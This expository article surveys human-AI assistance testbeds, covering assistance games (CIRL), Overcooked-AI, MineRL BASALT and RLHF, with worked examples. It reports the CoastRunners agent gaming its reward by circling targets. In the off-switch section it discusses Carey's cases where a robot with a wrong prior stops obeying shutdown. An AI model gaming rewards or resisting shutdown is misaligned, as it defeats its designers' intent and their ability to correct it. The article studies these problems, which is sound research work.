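# Testbeds for human-AI assistance and coordination: Overcooked-AI, MineRL BASALT and assistance-game gridworlds, and what changed when alignment research moved to chat data

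## What is an assistance testbed, and what problem was it built to study?

An assistance testbed is a small simulated world, with fixed rules and a fixed way of scoring, in which researchers train and compare agents that are meant to do what a person wants. An agent here is a program that observes a situation and chooses actions. Between about 2014 and 2022, researchers in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend) built several testbeds. Some were grids of a few dozen squares. Overcooked-AI was a cooking game for two players, and MineRL BASALT was a set of tasks in the block-building video game Minecraft. Researchers built the grids and the Minecraft tasks because people are bad at writing down what they want in a form a machine can optimise. They built Overcooked-AI, where the goal is fixed and known, to find out whether agents trained only with other agents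 could work with a person.

### When the reward misses the intent

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives a number called the reward, computed by a function that somebody has to write. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that maps situations to actions, to increase the total reward.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a reward function that went wrong in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed the score would reflect how well the boat raced. Instead, its agent circled in a lagoon, repeatedly knocking over three targets as they reappeared. It caught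 fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored about 20 percent more on average than human players.

The learning algorithm worked correctly, since circling was the best way to play the game as scored. DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, described the points as a shaping reward, which is given for partial progress to make a task easier to learn, and noted that this one changed which policy was optimal.

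Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that agents wrongly treat a reward function as the complete definition of good behaviour in every possible situation, when it is only evidence, possibly flawed, of what the designer wants. Many other things people do are also evidence. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show how a robot could learn about the intended reward from demonstrations, comparisons, a shove that corrects its arm, or a person reaching for the off switch. The agent then has to learn its goal from people, and researchers need a testbed to check whether it has.

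### From decision processes to the assistance game

Reinforcement learning problems are standardly formulated as Markov decision processes, or MDPs. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. To make later rewards count for less, the designer usually picks a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35 percent of its value.

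An MDP assumes that the agent sees the whole state. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent sees only part of the state and has to keep a belief, which is a probability for each possible version of the unseen part. A card player, for example, cannot see the other players' hands. An assistant has the same problem even when it can see every object in the room, because it cannot see what the person is trying to do.

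Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes a record of someone's behaviour and looks for the reward function that the behaviour maximises. In CoastRunners, it could be used to infer from human races that people care about finishing, and the boat could then be trained on that goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) raised two objections to IRL. The first is that a robot that watches someone make coffee and adopts the inferred reward as its own would try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by defining the robot's objective as reward *for the human*. The second objection is harder to address. IRL assumes that the person acts efficiently, as though nobody were learning from them, but making coffee as fast as possible is a poor way to teach someone else to make it. A good teacher explains the steps and shows where the spare coffee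 is, and a good pupil asks what an unfamiliar button does.

Their remedy was a game for two players, which they named cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) and which later papers call an assistance game. It has these parts:

- a set of states of the shared world;
- two action sets, one for the human and one for the robot;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of the next state from the current state and both actions;
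- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, one of which, θ, encodes what this human wants;
- a single reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which pays both players the same amount for the state s, the human's action a_H and the robot's action a_R;
- a probability distribution over starting states and values of θ, and a discount factor γ.

Play begins with a random draw of a starting state and a θ. The human sees θ. The robot does not, though it knows the distribution that θ came from. At each step both players see the state, both act, and each sees what the other did. The robot's policy can draw only on this history of states and actions, so whatever it learns about θ during play it learns from the human's conduct. A pair of policies, π_H for the human and π_R for the robot, is as good as the discounted reward it earns on average, counting steps from t = 0:

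J(π_H, π_R) = E[Σ γ^t R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)]

E is the average over the draw of θ and the starting state, and over any randomness in the world or the policies. θ can be something other than a place or an object. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding task where θ is the set of tests the finished program should pass.

Much of this existed before 2016. Fern and Tadepalli (2010) introduced the hidden-goal MDP, a POMDP in which only the user's goal is hidden from the assistant. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) developed it further in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* and tested it with people. Both papers treated the user as a part of the environment to be predicted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead made the human a second decision-maker, who can choose an action partly to inform the robot.

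A small example from their paper shows why that matters. The human wants paperclips and staples, and θ is the value of a paperclip, with 1 − θ the value of a staple. The human goes first and can make two items in any mix. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ = 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips. A human acting alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, since one of each is worth only 1. But a robot that started with all values of θ equally likely, and took this as expert behaviour, would conclude that θ lies between 0.5 and 1, guess 0.75, and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human makes one of each, the robot infers near-indifference and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.04 and the pair gains about 3.2. The human teaches and the robot learns because they share the reward, without separate instructions to do either.

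Finding the best pair of policies is hard, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the problem reduces to a POMDP for a single decision-maker, and that the robot needs to track only the current state and its belief about θ. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still sets the game up this way, and the robot updates its belief after each human action. It uses Bayes' rule, multiplying the old probability of each θ by the probability that a human with that θ would have acted as this one did, then rescaling the results to sum to 1. For example, a person might be building one of two block shapes, which are equally likely at the start. If people who want the first shape put the next block to the side 80 percent of the time, and people who want the second do so 40 percent of the time, then seeing one block put to the side raises the robot's belief in the first shape from one half to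 two thirds.

### Where the human comes from

Those figures of 80 and 40 percent must come from a human model, a program that predicts or imitates what a person would do. An assistant that relies on a bad human model will draw wrong conclusions even from clear behaviour. Researchers also need human models to train agents in place of real people, because reinforcement learning takes far more practice than volunteers will do.

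One way to get a stand-in is behaviour cloning. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019), which introduced Overcooked-AI, describes this as ordinary supervised learning, in which a network is trained on recordings of people playing to predict the action they took in each situation. The researchers made two such models from separate recordings. They trained their agent with one and tested it with the other, which they called the proxy human, so that the agent wasn't tested on the same imitation it had practised with.

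In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself and needs no human data. This method had produced very strong players of competitive games such as Go. Overcooked-AI was built to test whether it also produces good partners.

Having the assistant copy the user is a poor substitute for the game, because the assistant may have different actions available, and the most useful thing it can do is often something the user never does. Fern and colleagues warned against confusing assistance with imitation, since people expect a secretary to learn their habits but not to replace them.

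### Learning from comparisons

Behaviour cloning and IRL both need someone who can perform the task. Often people can only recognise a good result when they see one. For those cases Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used preference comparisons. They showed people pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, of an agent playing an Atari game or moving a simulated robot, and asked which was better. From the answers they trained a reward model, a network that gives each clip a score r, using a formula that goes back to Bradley and Terry's statistical work of 1952:

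P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person picks A is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73 percent. Equal scores give 50 percent, and a gap of three points gives about 95 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as likely as possible. Only the gap between scores matters, so adding ten points to every clip's score changes no prediction. Chess ratings predict the odds of a win in the same way, from the difference between two players' ratings.

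The formula is itself a rather simple model of a human. It assumes that people choose at random but lean towards the better option, more strongly as the gap between the options widens. To account for error, Christiano and colleagues had to add a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random, however obvious the choice.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts a reward model of this kind to work. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the version for language models in three steps:

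1. Contractors write good replies to a range of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. The model produces between four and nine replies to a prompt, contractors rank them, and a reward model trains on every pair in the ranking.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to score well on the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model of step 1.

Each training episode in step 3 consists of one prompt, one reply and one score. Christiano and colleagues remarked that their method could count as an instance of CIRL in which the human's only move is to state preferences. That seems formally right, but it leaves out most of what the two-player game was designed to capture. The person never acts in the world alongside the agent, so the agent has no human actions to complement and no behaviour to learn from between ratings. In the language-model version,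 the rater is usually not the person who needed help. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a contractor could interpret a prompt differently from what the user intended.

### Three tasks that are easy to confuse

The gridworlds, Overcooked-AI and BASALT test different abilities, although people often mention them together as tests of whether an AI system can work with humans. An agent could be excellent at one and very bad at the others.

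In an assistance-game gridworld, the assistant has to infer the player's goal, θ. The researcher and the player both know θ, but the assistant starts with only a short list of possibilities. Laidlaw and colleagues found that earlier small-scale games had around ten or fewer possible settings of the reward, and unrealistic goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones. But because the researcher knows the true goal, they can measure how much effort the assistant saved the player, and compare that with how much an assistant that knew the goal from the start would have saved.

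Overcooked-AI has no hidden goal. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, dish up the soup and serve it, and each delivery earns both of them 20 points. Human players learn the goal before they start. In *CooT* (2025), a later study that used the game, the instructions were to serve as many orders as possible before the level ended. In the terms of the assistance game, Θ has a single member, known to everyone. The agent does not know how its partner will play, for instance whether the other cook is about to fetch an onion or a plate. The game therefore suits research on zero-shot coordination, which means working well with a partner the agent never met in training. It tests whether an agent can coordinate with a partner, but not whether it can infer a hidden goal, which is the part of assistance that CIRL was invented for.

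Researchers can give a player in Overcooked-AI a hidden preference that the game's own score does not reflect. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) considers a version with tomatoes as well as onions, and a player who dislikes onions and picks up only tomatoes. An agent trained with partners who cared only about the ordinary score spoiled this player's tomato soup by adding onions.

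BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks) sets tasks whose goals are stated openly but are hard to program. One task is to make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it. People understand that instruction, but "scenic" is difficult to define in a reward function, so Shah and colleagues supplied none and had people watch pairs of videos and judge which agent did better. *BEDD* (2023), a dataset built from the contest, notes that most benchmarks for learning from human feedback do not need the feedback to establish what the task is, whereas BASALT does. No human partner is in the world while the agent works, so BASALT does not test whether an agent can read a collaborator's moves or keep out of their way in a narrow kitchen.

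In order of date, the main testbeds were:

- **2014:** Fern and colleagues published two game-like domains with human players. In one, an assistant opens doors on a grid for a player who is fetching an object; in the other, it helps to cook one of eight recipes.
- **2016:** Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined CIRL and tried it on a grid that a robot must learn to navigate.
- **2018 to 2020:** Several groups built further small assistance games.
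- **2019:** Carroll and colleagues released Overcooked-AI, with five kitchen layouts.
- **2021:** Shah and colleagues proposed BASALT, with four Minecraft tasks. The first contest ran at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS that year, as the organisers' *Retrospective on the 2021 BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) records.
- **2022:** A second BASALT contest followed at NeurIPS. According to *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023), its aim was to encourage work on fine-tuning large pretrained models with human feedback.

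## What did the assistance-game gridworlds show about inferring a goal?

In these gridworlds, an assistant could often infer a person's goal from one or two moves, and it did best when the person chose those moves with the assistant in mind. But nearly all of the people were simulated, and the assistant usually started with a list of possible goals that included the right one.

In the door-opening grid and the kitchen that Fern and colleagues built in 2014, the assistant looked for the action that would save the player the most effort on average across the goals that were still possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat this as a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) in which θ, the reward parameter, specifies one goal state. In this special case, however, the player has no reason to make the goal easier to infer.

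### How much teaching is worth

The paperclips-and-staples game is small enough to solve by hand. In one example, θ = 0.49, so a paperclip is worth 0.49 and a staple 0.51. As before, the robot expects expert behaviour and acts on the average of the θ values that fit what it saw.

| The human makes | Value | The robot concludes | The robot makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | θ is below 0.5, on average 0.25 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
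| 1 of each | 1.00 | θ is 0.5 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| 2 paperclips | 0.98 | θ is above 0.5, on average 0.75 | 90 paperclips | 44.10 | 45.08 |

The expert's choice, two staples, leaves the pair about 4 worse off than one of each.

An expert would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5, but a human who takes the robot into account should do so whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Two paperclips followed by 90 more are worth 92θ, which exceeds the 51 from starting with one of each only when θ is above 51/92, or about 0.55. The same calculation for staples gives the lower limit of 41/92, or about 0.45. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the same range for the best pair of policies.

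If every θ is equally likely, expert behaviour earns 69 on average and teaching adds only about 0.27, less than half a percent. The gain is this small because most values of θ are far enough from 0.5 that choosing two of the preferred item conveys the preference well enough. So the example gives no reason to think that acting as an expert usually loses much.

### Driving a robot around a grid

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for the effect in a bigger task, navigation on a grid. A simulated human drove the robot for the first half of the time steps while the robot observed. The robot then started from a random square and had to earn reward on its own. The reward at each square was a weighted sum of either 3 or 10 features, each strongest at a known spot and weaker further away. The weights were the hidden θ, and the researchers drew 500 random sets of them.

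They compared two ways of driving. The expert went for as much reward as possible. The instructive driver chose a path τ to maximise

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) measures how much of each feature the path passes through, so the first term is the reward earned on the way. φ_θ is the mix of features the robot would expect to see from someone with this θ. The second term is a penalty for showing the robot a different mix, and η sets its size. In the paper's illustrated example, the map has two good areas. The expert drove straight to the better one and stayed there, and the robot learned little else about the map, while the instructive driver visited both areas.

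The main measure was regret, the value the robot would have collected if it had known θ minus the value it did collect. Instructive driving gave lower regret than expert driving. It also led the robot to infer a reward that was closer to the true one and implied paths closer to those the true reward implied. The advantage on these last two measures was larger with 3 features than with 10, which the researchers took to mean that 3 features are easier to teach.

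A second experiment varied how reliably the robot expected the human to choose well. Regret was lowest in the middle of the range. A robot that expects random driving learns nothing from a path, but if it expects perfect driving, many values of θ predict the same best path, and the human cannot show by driving which one is correct.

The simulated teacher was designed around the robot's learning algorithm, an advantage a real user would lack. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged a related gap in their theory. The best pair of policies assumes that someone can program both players to follow a joint plan, which isn't possible for the human.

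### Why the game was expensive to solve

Even when both players could be programmed, exact solutions could be computed only for the smallest games. In the version of CIRL with a single decision-maker, an imaginary coordinator directs both players. The coordinator cannot see the human's goal, θ, so it must give the human a rule that covers every possible goal, such as "prepare bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup". With |A_H| human actions, |A_R| robot actions and |Θ| goals, the coordinator has |A_H|^|Θ| × |A_R| options at each step. Suppose each player can prepare one of three ingredients or nothing, and there are six recipes. The human then has 4^6 = 4,096 possible rules, and combining each with the robot's four actions gives 16,384 options. The running time of exact POMDP methods grows exponentially with the number of options.

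Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed the human's rules from the count. A Bellman update finds the value of a plan by working backwards from the last step, adding the reward at each step to the discounted value of what follows. By the time the algorithm evaluates a robot plan σ, that plan already includes the robot's reply to each thing the human might do. The human knows θ. So for each θ the algorithm can compute the human's best action directly and discard the others:

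α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ max_{a_H} Σ_{s′} T(s, a_H, a_R, s′) α_{v(a_H)}(s′)

In this formula, s contains both the visible world and θ, T is the probability of moving to the next state s′, and v(a_H) is the part of the plan that follows the human's action a_H. In the six-recipe kitchen, the number of options per step falls from 16,384 to the robot's own 4, and Malik and colleagues proved that the resulting policy is still optimal.

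The same change let them drop the assumption that the human always picks the best action. They could replace the maximum with an average over a noisy human's actions. For example, the human might pick each action with probability proportional to exp(β × its value), where a higher β means a more reliable human. With only two actions, this is the Bradley-Terry formula that reward models use.

Their test was a cooking game. On each turn, both players prepare one unit of an ingredient or do nothing, and both earn 1 if they complete the recipe the human wants. With two ingredients and two recipes, the standard method took 4.4 seconds and the new one took 0.07. With three recipes, they took 395 seconds and 0.11 seconds. The standard method ran out of memory with four or more recipes, while the new one solved six recipes in 0.3 seconds. With three ingredients, the new method took five seconds, and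 the standard one had not finished after two hours.

These very large speed-ups were on very small problems, and for bigger kitchens Malik and colleagues had to use approximate search. With four ingredients and four recipes, their version scored 0.63 on average with a fixed number of samples, compared with 0.43 and 0.51 for two existing methods.

### Did the robot need to expect a teacher?

Because Malik and colleagues could solve the game, they could examine what good play looks like. In one case the human wants either a sandwich (one meat, two bread) or a soup (one meat, one bread, two tomatoes). The robot begins with meat, which both recipes need. A human who ignores the robot might now prepare bread, which also fits both recipes, so the robot wouldn't learn which one the human wants. In the CIRL solution the human prepares tomatoes for soup and does nothing for a sandwich. The robot can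 infer from the human doing nothing that the goal is a sandwich, since someone who wanted soup would have started on the tomatoes. The pair can prepare four items in two turns and a sandwich needs only three, so they can still finish it in time.

With three ingredients, pairs following the CIRL solution always completed the right recipe. When the human acted as if alone and the robot used ordinary IRL, the pair failed up to half the time.

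Malik and colleagues also tested how much each player contributed, using four recipes and pairing four kinds of human with robots designed for each kind. Averaged over the robots, humans who taught succeeded 94 percent of the time if fully rational and 91 percent if noisy, compared with 70 percent and 41 percent for humans who did not teach. The robot's design mattered much less. Robots designed for a rational teacher succeeded 77 percent of the time on average, and those designed for a rational human acting alone succeeded 76 percent of the time. Only the robot designed for a noisy human acting alone was clearly worse, at 66 percent. In this kitchen, most of the benefit came from a human who chose informative actions, and a robot running plain IRL could use those actions almost as well as one built for CIRL.

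So it matters whether real people teach. Malik and colleagues ran what they called a very preliminary pilot study with 12 participants, ten of whom had a technical background. Each participant cooked with a CIRL robot and an IRL robot, once at each level from two to five recipes. Overall, the CIRL robot's advantage was marginal (p = 0.08), and it was clearly better only with five recipes. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the CIRL robot.

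The experimenters told participants which robot was a "student" expecting to be taught and which was an "observer", so the preference may partly reflect the labels. I think the participants' own descriptions are more informative than the ratings. Many reported behaving the same way with both robots, and one said she had picked ingredients to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible, which is teaching, and she did this with the observer as well.

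### Asking, waiting and keeping options open

The full game is hard to solve because the human reacts to the robot's beliefs. If the human instead follows a fixed policy that depends only on the visible state and the goal θ, that policy can be treated as part of the environment, and the game becomes an ordinary POMDP. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) used this equivalence to compare assistance with the more common approach of learning a reward first and then acting on it. An assistant that solves the POMDP uses a single policy for learning and acting, so it can learn part of the goal, act on it, and then ask a question.

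The paper illustrates the difference in a small kitchen. A robot must bake a pie but does not know which filling the person wants, and the person is busy elsewhere. Every pie needs dough, so the robot makes the dough while it waits. In another version, the apples may have worms, and the robot does not know whether the person wants bad apples in the compost or the bin. It asks only if it finds a worm. A system that must finish its questions before starting work would have to ask about worms every time or never.

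These behaviours follow from the mathematics of planning under uncertainty, so the kitchen is more of a demonstration than a test that could have failed. Its simplified setup also leaves out the teaching human. The same reasoning extends to other problems. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) treats avoiding side effects as an assistance game between an AI system and its designer, in which the system should do its task while preserving its ability to pursue other goals, in case the true reward involves them.

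The robot may be able to learn about θ even before the person acts. Shah observes in his dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, that people have usually arranged a room to suit themselves before a robot enters it. The robot can therefore infer something about θ from the room alone, particularly about what it should leave as it is. This inference is biased towards the status quo when used by itself, so Shah treats it as a starting belief that the robot updates as it interacts with the person.

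All these methods compute the assistant's behaviour from an explicit human model. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* instead trained two agents together by reinforcement learning, only one of which was told the current task. They learned to share and seek information, and to ask and answer questions, without being programmed to communicate. A human working with the trained assistant did significantly better than a human working alone. This is some of the better evidence that interactive assistance can carry over from artificial partners to people, although the tasks were simple.

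### The off switch, and what happens when the model is wrong

Uncertainty about θ also gives a robot a reason to let people switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) showed this with a robot considering an action whose value to the human, U, is known to the human but not to the robot. The robot can act at once, with expected value E[U], switch itself off, with value 0, or wait and let the human decide. A rational human allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This is never less than the value of either other option, and it is strictly more than both whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

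Suppose the robot assigns a 70 percent chance to U = 10 and a 30 percent chance to U = −20. On average, acting at once is worth 7 − 6 = 1, while waiting is worth 7 because the human blocks the action if U = −20.

Real people make mistakes, so whether the robot should wait depends on how unsure it is compared with how reliable the human is. If the human decides wrongly 20 percent of the time, waiting in this example is worth 4.4, still well above the 1 from acting. But if the robot is 95 percent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 8.5 and waiting only 7.4, so it acts. The argument also requires the human to know at least as much about U as the robot does. A human who cannot see what the robot has seen may switch it off for a bad reason, and a robot that knows this has less reason to wait.

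In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Ryan Carey objects that all of this depends on the robot having the right model. (A corrigible system lets people correct it or shut it down.) Carey constructed cases in which an error in the reward function's parameters removes the incentive to obey a shutdown command. If the designers in the example above forgot the harmful case, the robot's prior would give U = −20 a probability of zero. When the human reached for the switch, the robot could only interpret this as a mistake. More evidence would not help, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability from zero. A wrong model of the human can do similar damage, for instance if it makes the robot treat a deliberate command as noise.

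One reply is that designers should spread the prior widely and assume that people are fairly reliable. This helps when the robot considers the right possibilities but assigns them the wrong probabilities. It doesn't help when nobody thought of the right possibility, which is the harder case and probably the more common one outside a gridworld. Carey suggested looking for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small, verified module, though he noted that the simple ways of doing this also have difficulties.

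Wrong models of the human also cause problems when shutdown isn't involved. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studied people who are still learning what they like, using the standard problem of choosing repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. In simulations, an assistant with the correct model of how the person learns lowered regret for most kinds of learner. An assistant that assumed the person already knew their preferences and only made occasional errors could leave them worse off than having no assistant.

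Du, Tiomkin and colleagues point to a wrong list of candidate goals as another cause of failure. In one illustration, a robot mistakenly infers that a person wants a particular door open. They propose that the robot instead skip the inference and increase the person's empowerment, which is roughly how much the person's actions influence what happens next. The robot then opens doors that lead somewhere new, but not one that is too small for the person or one that leads to a place they can already reach. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) developed a version that scales to Overcooked. Increasing empowerment seems a sensible fallback when the goal is unclear. But when the person's destination is obvious, a robot that recognises it and carries their bags there will help more than one that only opens doors.

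### Short lists of goals, and what came later

Hadfield-Menell told AXRP (2021), a podcast on alignment research, that assistance games mainly provide a way of thinking about AI that doesn't assume an obvious and measurable goal. The experiments achieved this only partly, because researchers still had to write short lists of recipes or features for the assistant to choose from. Laidlaw and colleagues later built a Minecraft assistance game with about 10^400 possible goals, but for years most work stayed small in scale.

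*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) gave the assistant more evidence by letting the human speak as well as act, which earlier assistance games had mostly not allowed. The assistant considers the plans a person might have in mind and uses a language model to estimate how likely the person would be to give a certain instruction under each plan. It combines this estimate with evidence from the person's movements, so an ambiguous request for a key can become clear once the assistant sees which door the person is walking towards. On a grid of doors, keys and gems, and in a simulated household, the method beat GPT-4V, a language model that could also process images, and came close to human raters' judgements about what the person wanted and how to help. The researchers still supplied the list of possible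 goals.

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues go back to the theory in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. They consider a human and an assistant who play together many times, and give what they describe as the first provably efficient learning algorithms for that setting. They measure the gap between what the pair earned and what the best joint policies would have earned in hindsight.

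*Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, from July 2026, returns to the problem of a robot with a bad prior. In its example, two blocks are in place and there are two possible target shapes. The first shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. The human and the robot each place one block. Suppose the human wants the first shape and puts a block at the side. A robot that expects a human acting alone assigns this move probability 1 if the human wants the first shape and 1/2 if the human wants the second. If its prior probability for the first shape was b, its updated probability is 2b/(1 + b).

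With b = 0.2, that comes to one third, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the human starts with the top block instead, the robot adds one at the side and completes the same wrong shape. For any b below one third, no move by the human gets the first shape built. Assuming a more rational human does not help, because the calculation already assumes a perfectly rational one.

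The remedy is for the robot to expect the person to teach it. Someone who wants the second shape loses nothing by starting with the top block, which no one who wanted the first shape would choose. The robot can then infer from a side block that the person wants the first shape. A robot that reasons this way becomes certain of the goal after one move, as long as its prior gave the true goal some probability. This partly answers Carey, because it deals with a badly weighted prior but not with a missing goal. It also complicates the result from Malik and colleagues' kitchen, where expecting a teacher made little difference to the robot's success.

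The proof covers what the paper calls action-separable games, in which, at the current state and belief, every possible goal has at least one best teaching action and no action is best for two different goals. The pair must also be able to get as much reward with teaching as if the robot had known the goal from the start. The guarantee holds in the limit where both players are perfectly rational. For these games, the algorithm's running time grows in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions each player has. The algorithm first checks whether a game qualifies and returns no solution if it doesn't.

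The paperclips-and-staples game does not qualify, because it has a continuous range of preferences but only three human actions, so many preferences must share an action. Teaching also requires a sacrifice from the human, who gives up 0.02 in reward at θ = 0.49. The researchers tested their method on the two-shape example without human participants, and left for later work games in which it takes several moves to reveal the goal.

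## What did the first Overcooked-AI experiments find about playing with people?

In an assistance game, the assistant has to work out what a person wants and also act alongside them without getting in the way. Carroll and colleagues used Overcooked-AI to study only the second task. Agents trained only with other agents played very well with each other but much worse with an imitation of a person. Agents trained with a fairly crude imitation of a person were better partners, both in simulation and in a study with 60 real people. The advantage was smaller with real people, and the statistical results depended partly on which games the researchers counted.

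Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, saw Overcooked-AI as a way around the difficulty of full assistance games. Deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, does not work well when it has to learn a person's preferences and coordinate with them at the same time. Most researchers had therefore dropped the second player and studied preference learning alone. Overcooked-AI instead keeps the second player and leaves out preference learning.

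Shah thought that alignment based on assistance games would eventually need this work, though he was less sure that assistance games were the right approach. He also described these links to alignment as after-the-fact rationalisations. He guessed that the project would help mainly by giving other researchers a convenient place to find and fix coordination problems early.

### Mistakes by opponents and mistakes by partners

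By 2019, agents trained by self-play and similar methods could compete with human experts at Go and at the team video game Dota, although human play was unfamiliar to them. Carroll and colleagues thought this was because the games were competitive, and illustrated the point with a game of two moves. The agent goes left or right, then the human does, and the payoff depends on both choices:

| | Human goes left | Human goes right |
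|---|---|---|
| **Agent goes left** | 1 | 8 |
| **Agent goes right** | 3 | 7 |

Suppose the game is zero-sum, so the agent tries to get a high number and the human a low one. The agent expects 1 if it goes left and 3 if it goes right, so it goes right. If the human then mistakenly goes right too, the agent gets 7. The mistake could only help the agent because it had planned for the best possible opponent.

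Now suppose both players receive the payoff. An agent that expects perfect play goes left, because the human can then go right and earn them both 8. If the human goes left by mistake, they both get 1, the worst result in the table.

An agent that knew how often the human made mistakes could do better. If the human picks the worse branch with probability p, going left is worth 8 − 7p on average and going right is worth 7 − 4p. Going right is better when p is above one third. But an agent trained only with a skilled copy of itself has learned to act as if p were close to zero.

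Agents that train together can also settle on conventions that nobody else would understand. Carroll and colleagues give an example from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. Agents had learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable. A person who didn't know this would take the hint literally.

OpenAI had reported that OpenAI Five, its Dota system, had "a rudimentary ability to be a teammate with humans" although it had trained only to beat other bots. Carroll and colleagues objected that mixed teams in such games might do well because the AI players are individually strong, even if they coordinate poorly with their human teammates.

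Researchers in human-robot interaction already knew that robots shouldn't treat people as perfect planners. According to NeurIPS (2019), the conference that accepted the paper, reviewers rated its contribution highly but wanted a clearer account of how it related to that earlier work. The paper added a test of the assumption that people plan perfectly in deep reinforcement learning, using an environment built to make coordination hard.

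### Five kitchens

Each kitchen is a small grid with onions, dishes, pots, counters and a serving area. At every timestep, a player can move up, down, left or right, do nothing, or interact with the square they face. Interacting might pick up an onion, put it in a pot or leave it on a counter, depending on what the square contains. The players earn 20 points for each three-onion soup they serve.

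Carroll and colleagues designed most of the layouts to be difficult either in how the players move or in how they divide the work:

- **Cramped Room** is a small shared space where the players easily collide.
- **Asymmetric Advantages** gives each player a separate area. One is better placed to fill the pots and the other to deliver soup, so the test is whether they choose jobs that suit their positions.
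- **Coordination Ring** is a narrow loop, and the players have to travel between opposite corners without blocking each other.
- **Forced Coordination** separates the players so that they can't collide, but neither can make and serve a soup alone. One has to pass onions and dishes to the other.
- **Counter Circuit** is a longer loop around a central counter. Players can carry onions all the way round, but it's faster to pass them across the counter, which is a less obvious strategy.

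The paper describes how coordination could fail in Asymmetric Advantages. One soup is ready and the other pot still needs an onion. The best plan is for the human to add the onion while the agent delivers the soup, but the human appears to be going for a plate. An agent that expects optimal play assumes the human will turn back for the onion, so it goes for a plate as well, and nobody fills the pot.

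### Simulated people and the agents that met them

Carroll and colleagues built their human models from recordings of people playing in pairs, whom they recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They discarded games that ended early or scored below roughly what one person could achieve alone. This left about 16 games per layout, each around 1,200 timesteps long. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) still uses these recordings to train and test agents.

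For each layout, the researchers used half of the games to train the behaviour-cloned model that agents would train with, which I'll call the clone, and the other half to train the proxy human. Both were small networks that chose actions based on 64 hand-picked features of the situation, such as the distance to the nearest onion. They sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers made a model act at random after three timesteps in the same position.

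In the first three layouts, most of these models scored about as well as an average person when paired with themselves. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, they scored much lower. The researchers trained several versions of each model and chose the pair by hand so that the proxy human scored slightly higher than the clone. They did this because they expected a real person to play better than an imitation.

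They then trained agents in three main ways:

- The **self-play agent** practised with itself.
- The **population-trained agent** came from a group of three that practised with one another. After each round, a copy of the best agent, with slightly altered training settings, replaced the worst. This method is called population-based training. The researchers thought the variety of partners might make its agents more adaptable.
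- The **clone-trained agent** practised with the clone, whose actions the learning algorithm treated as part of the environment.

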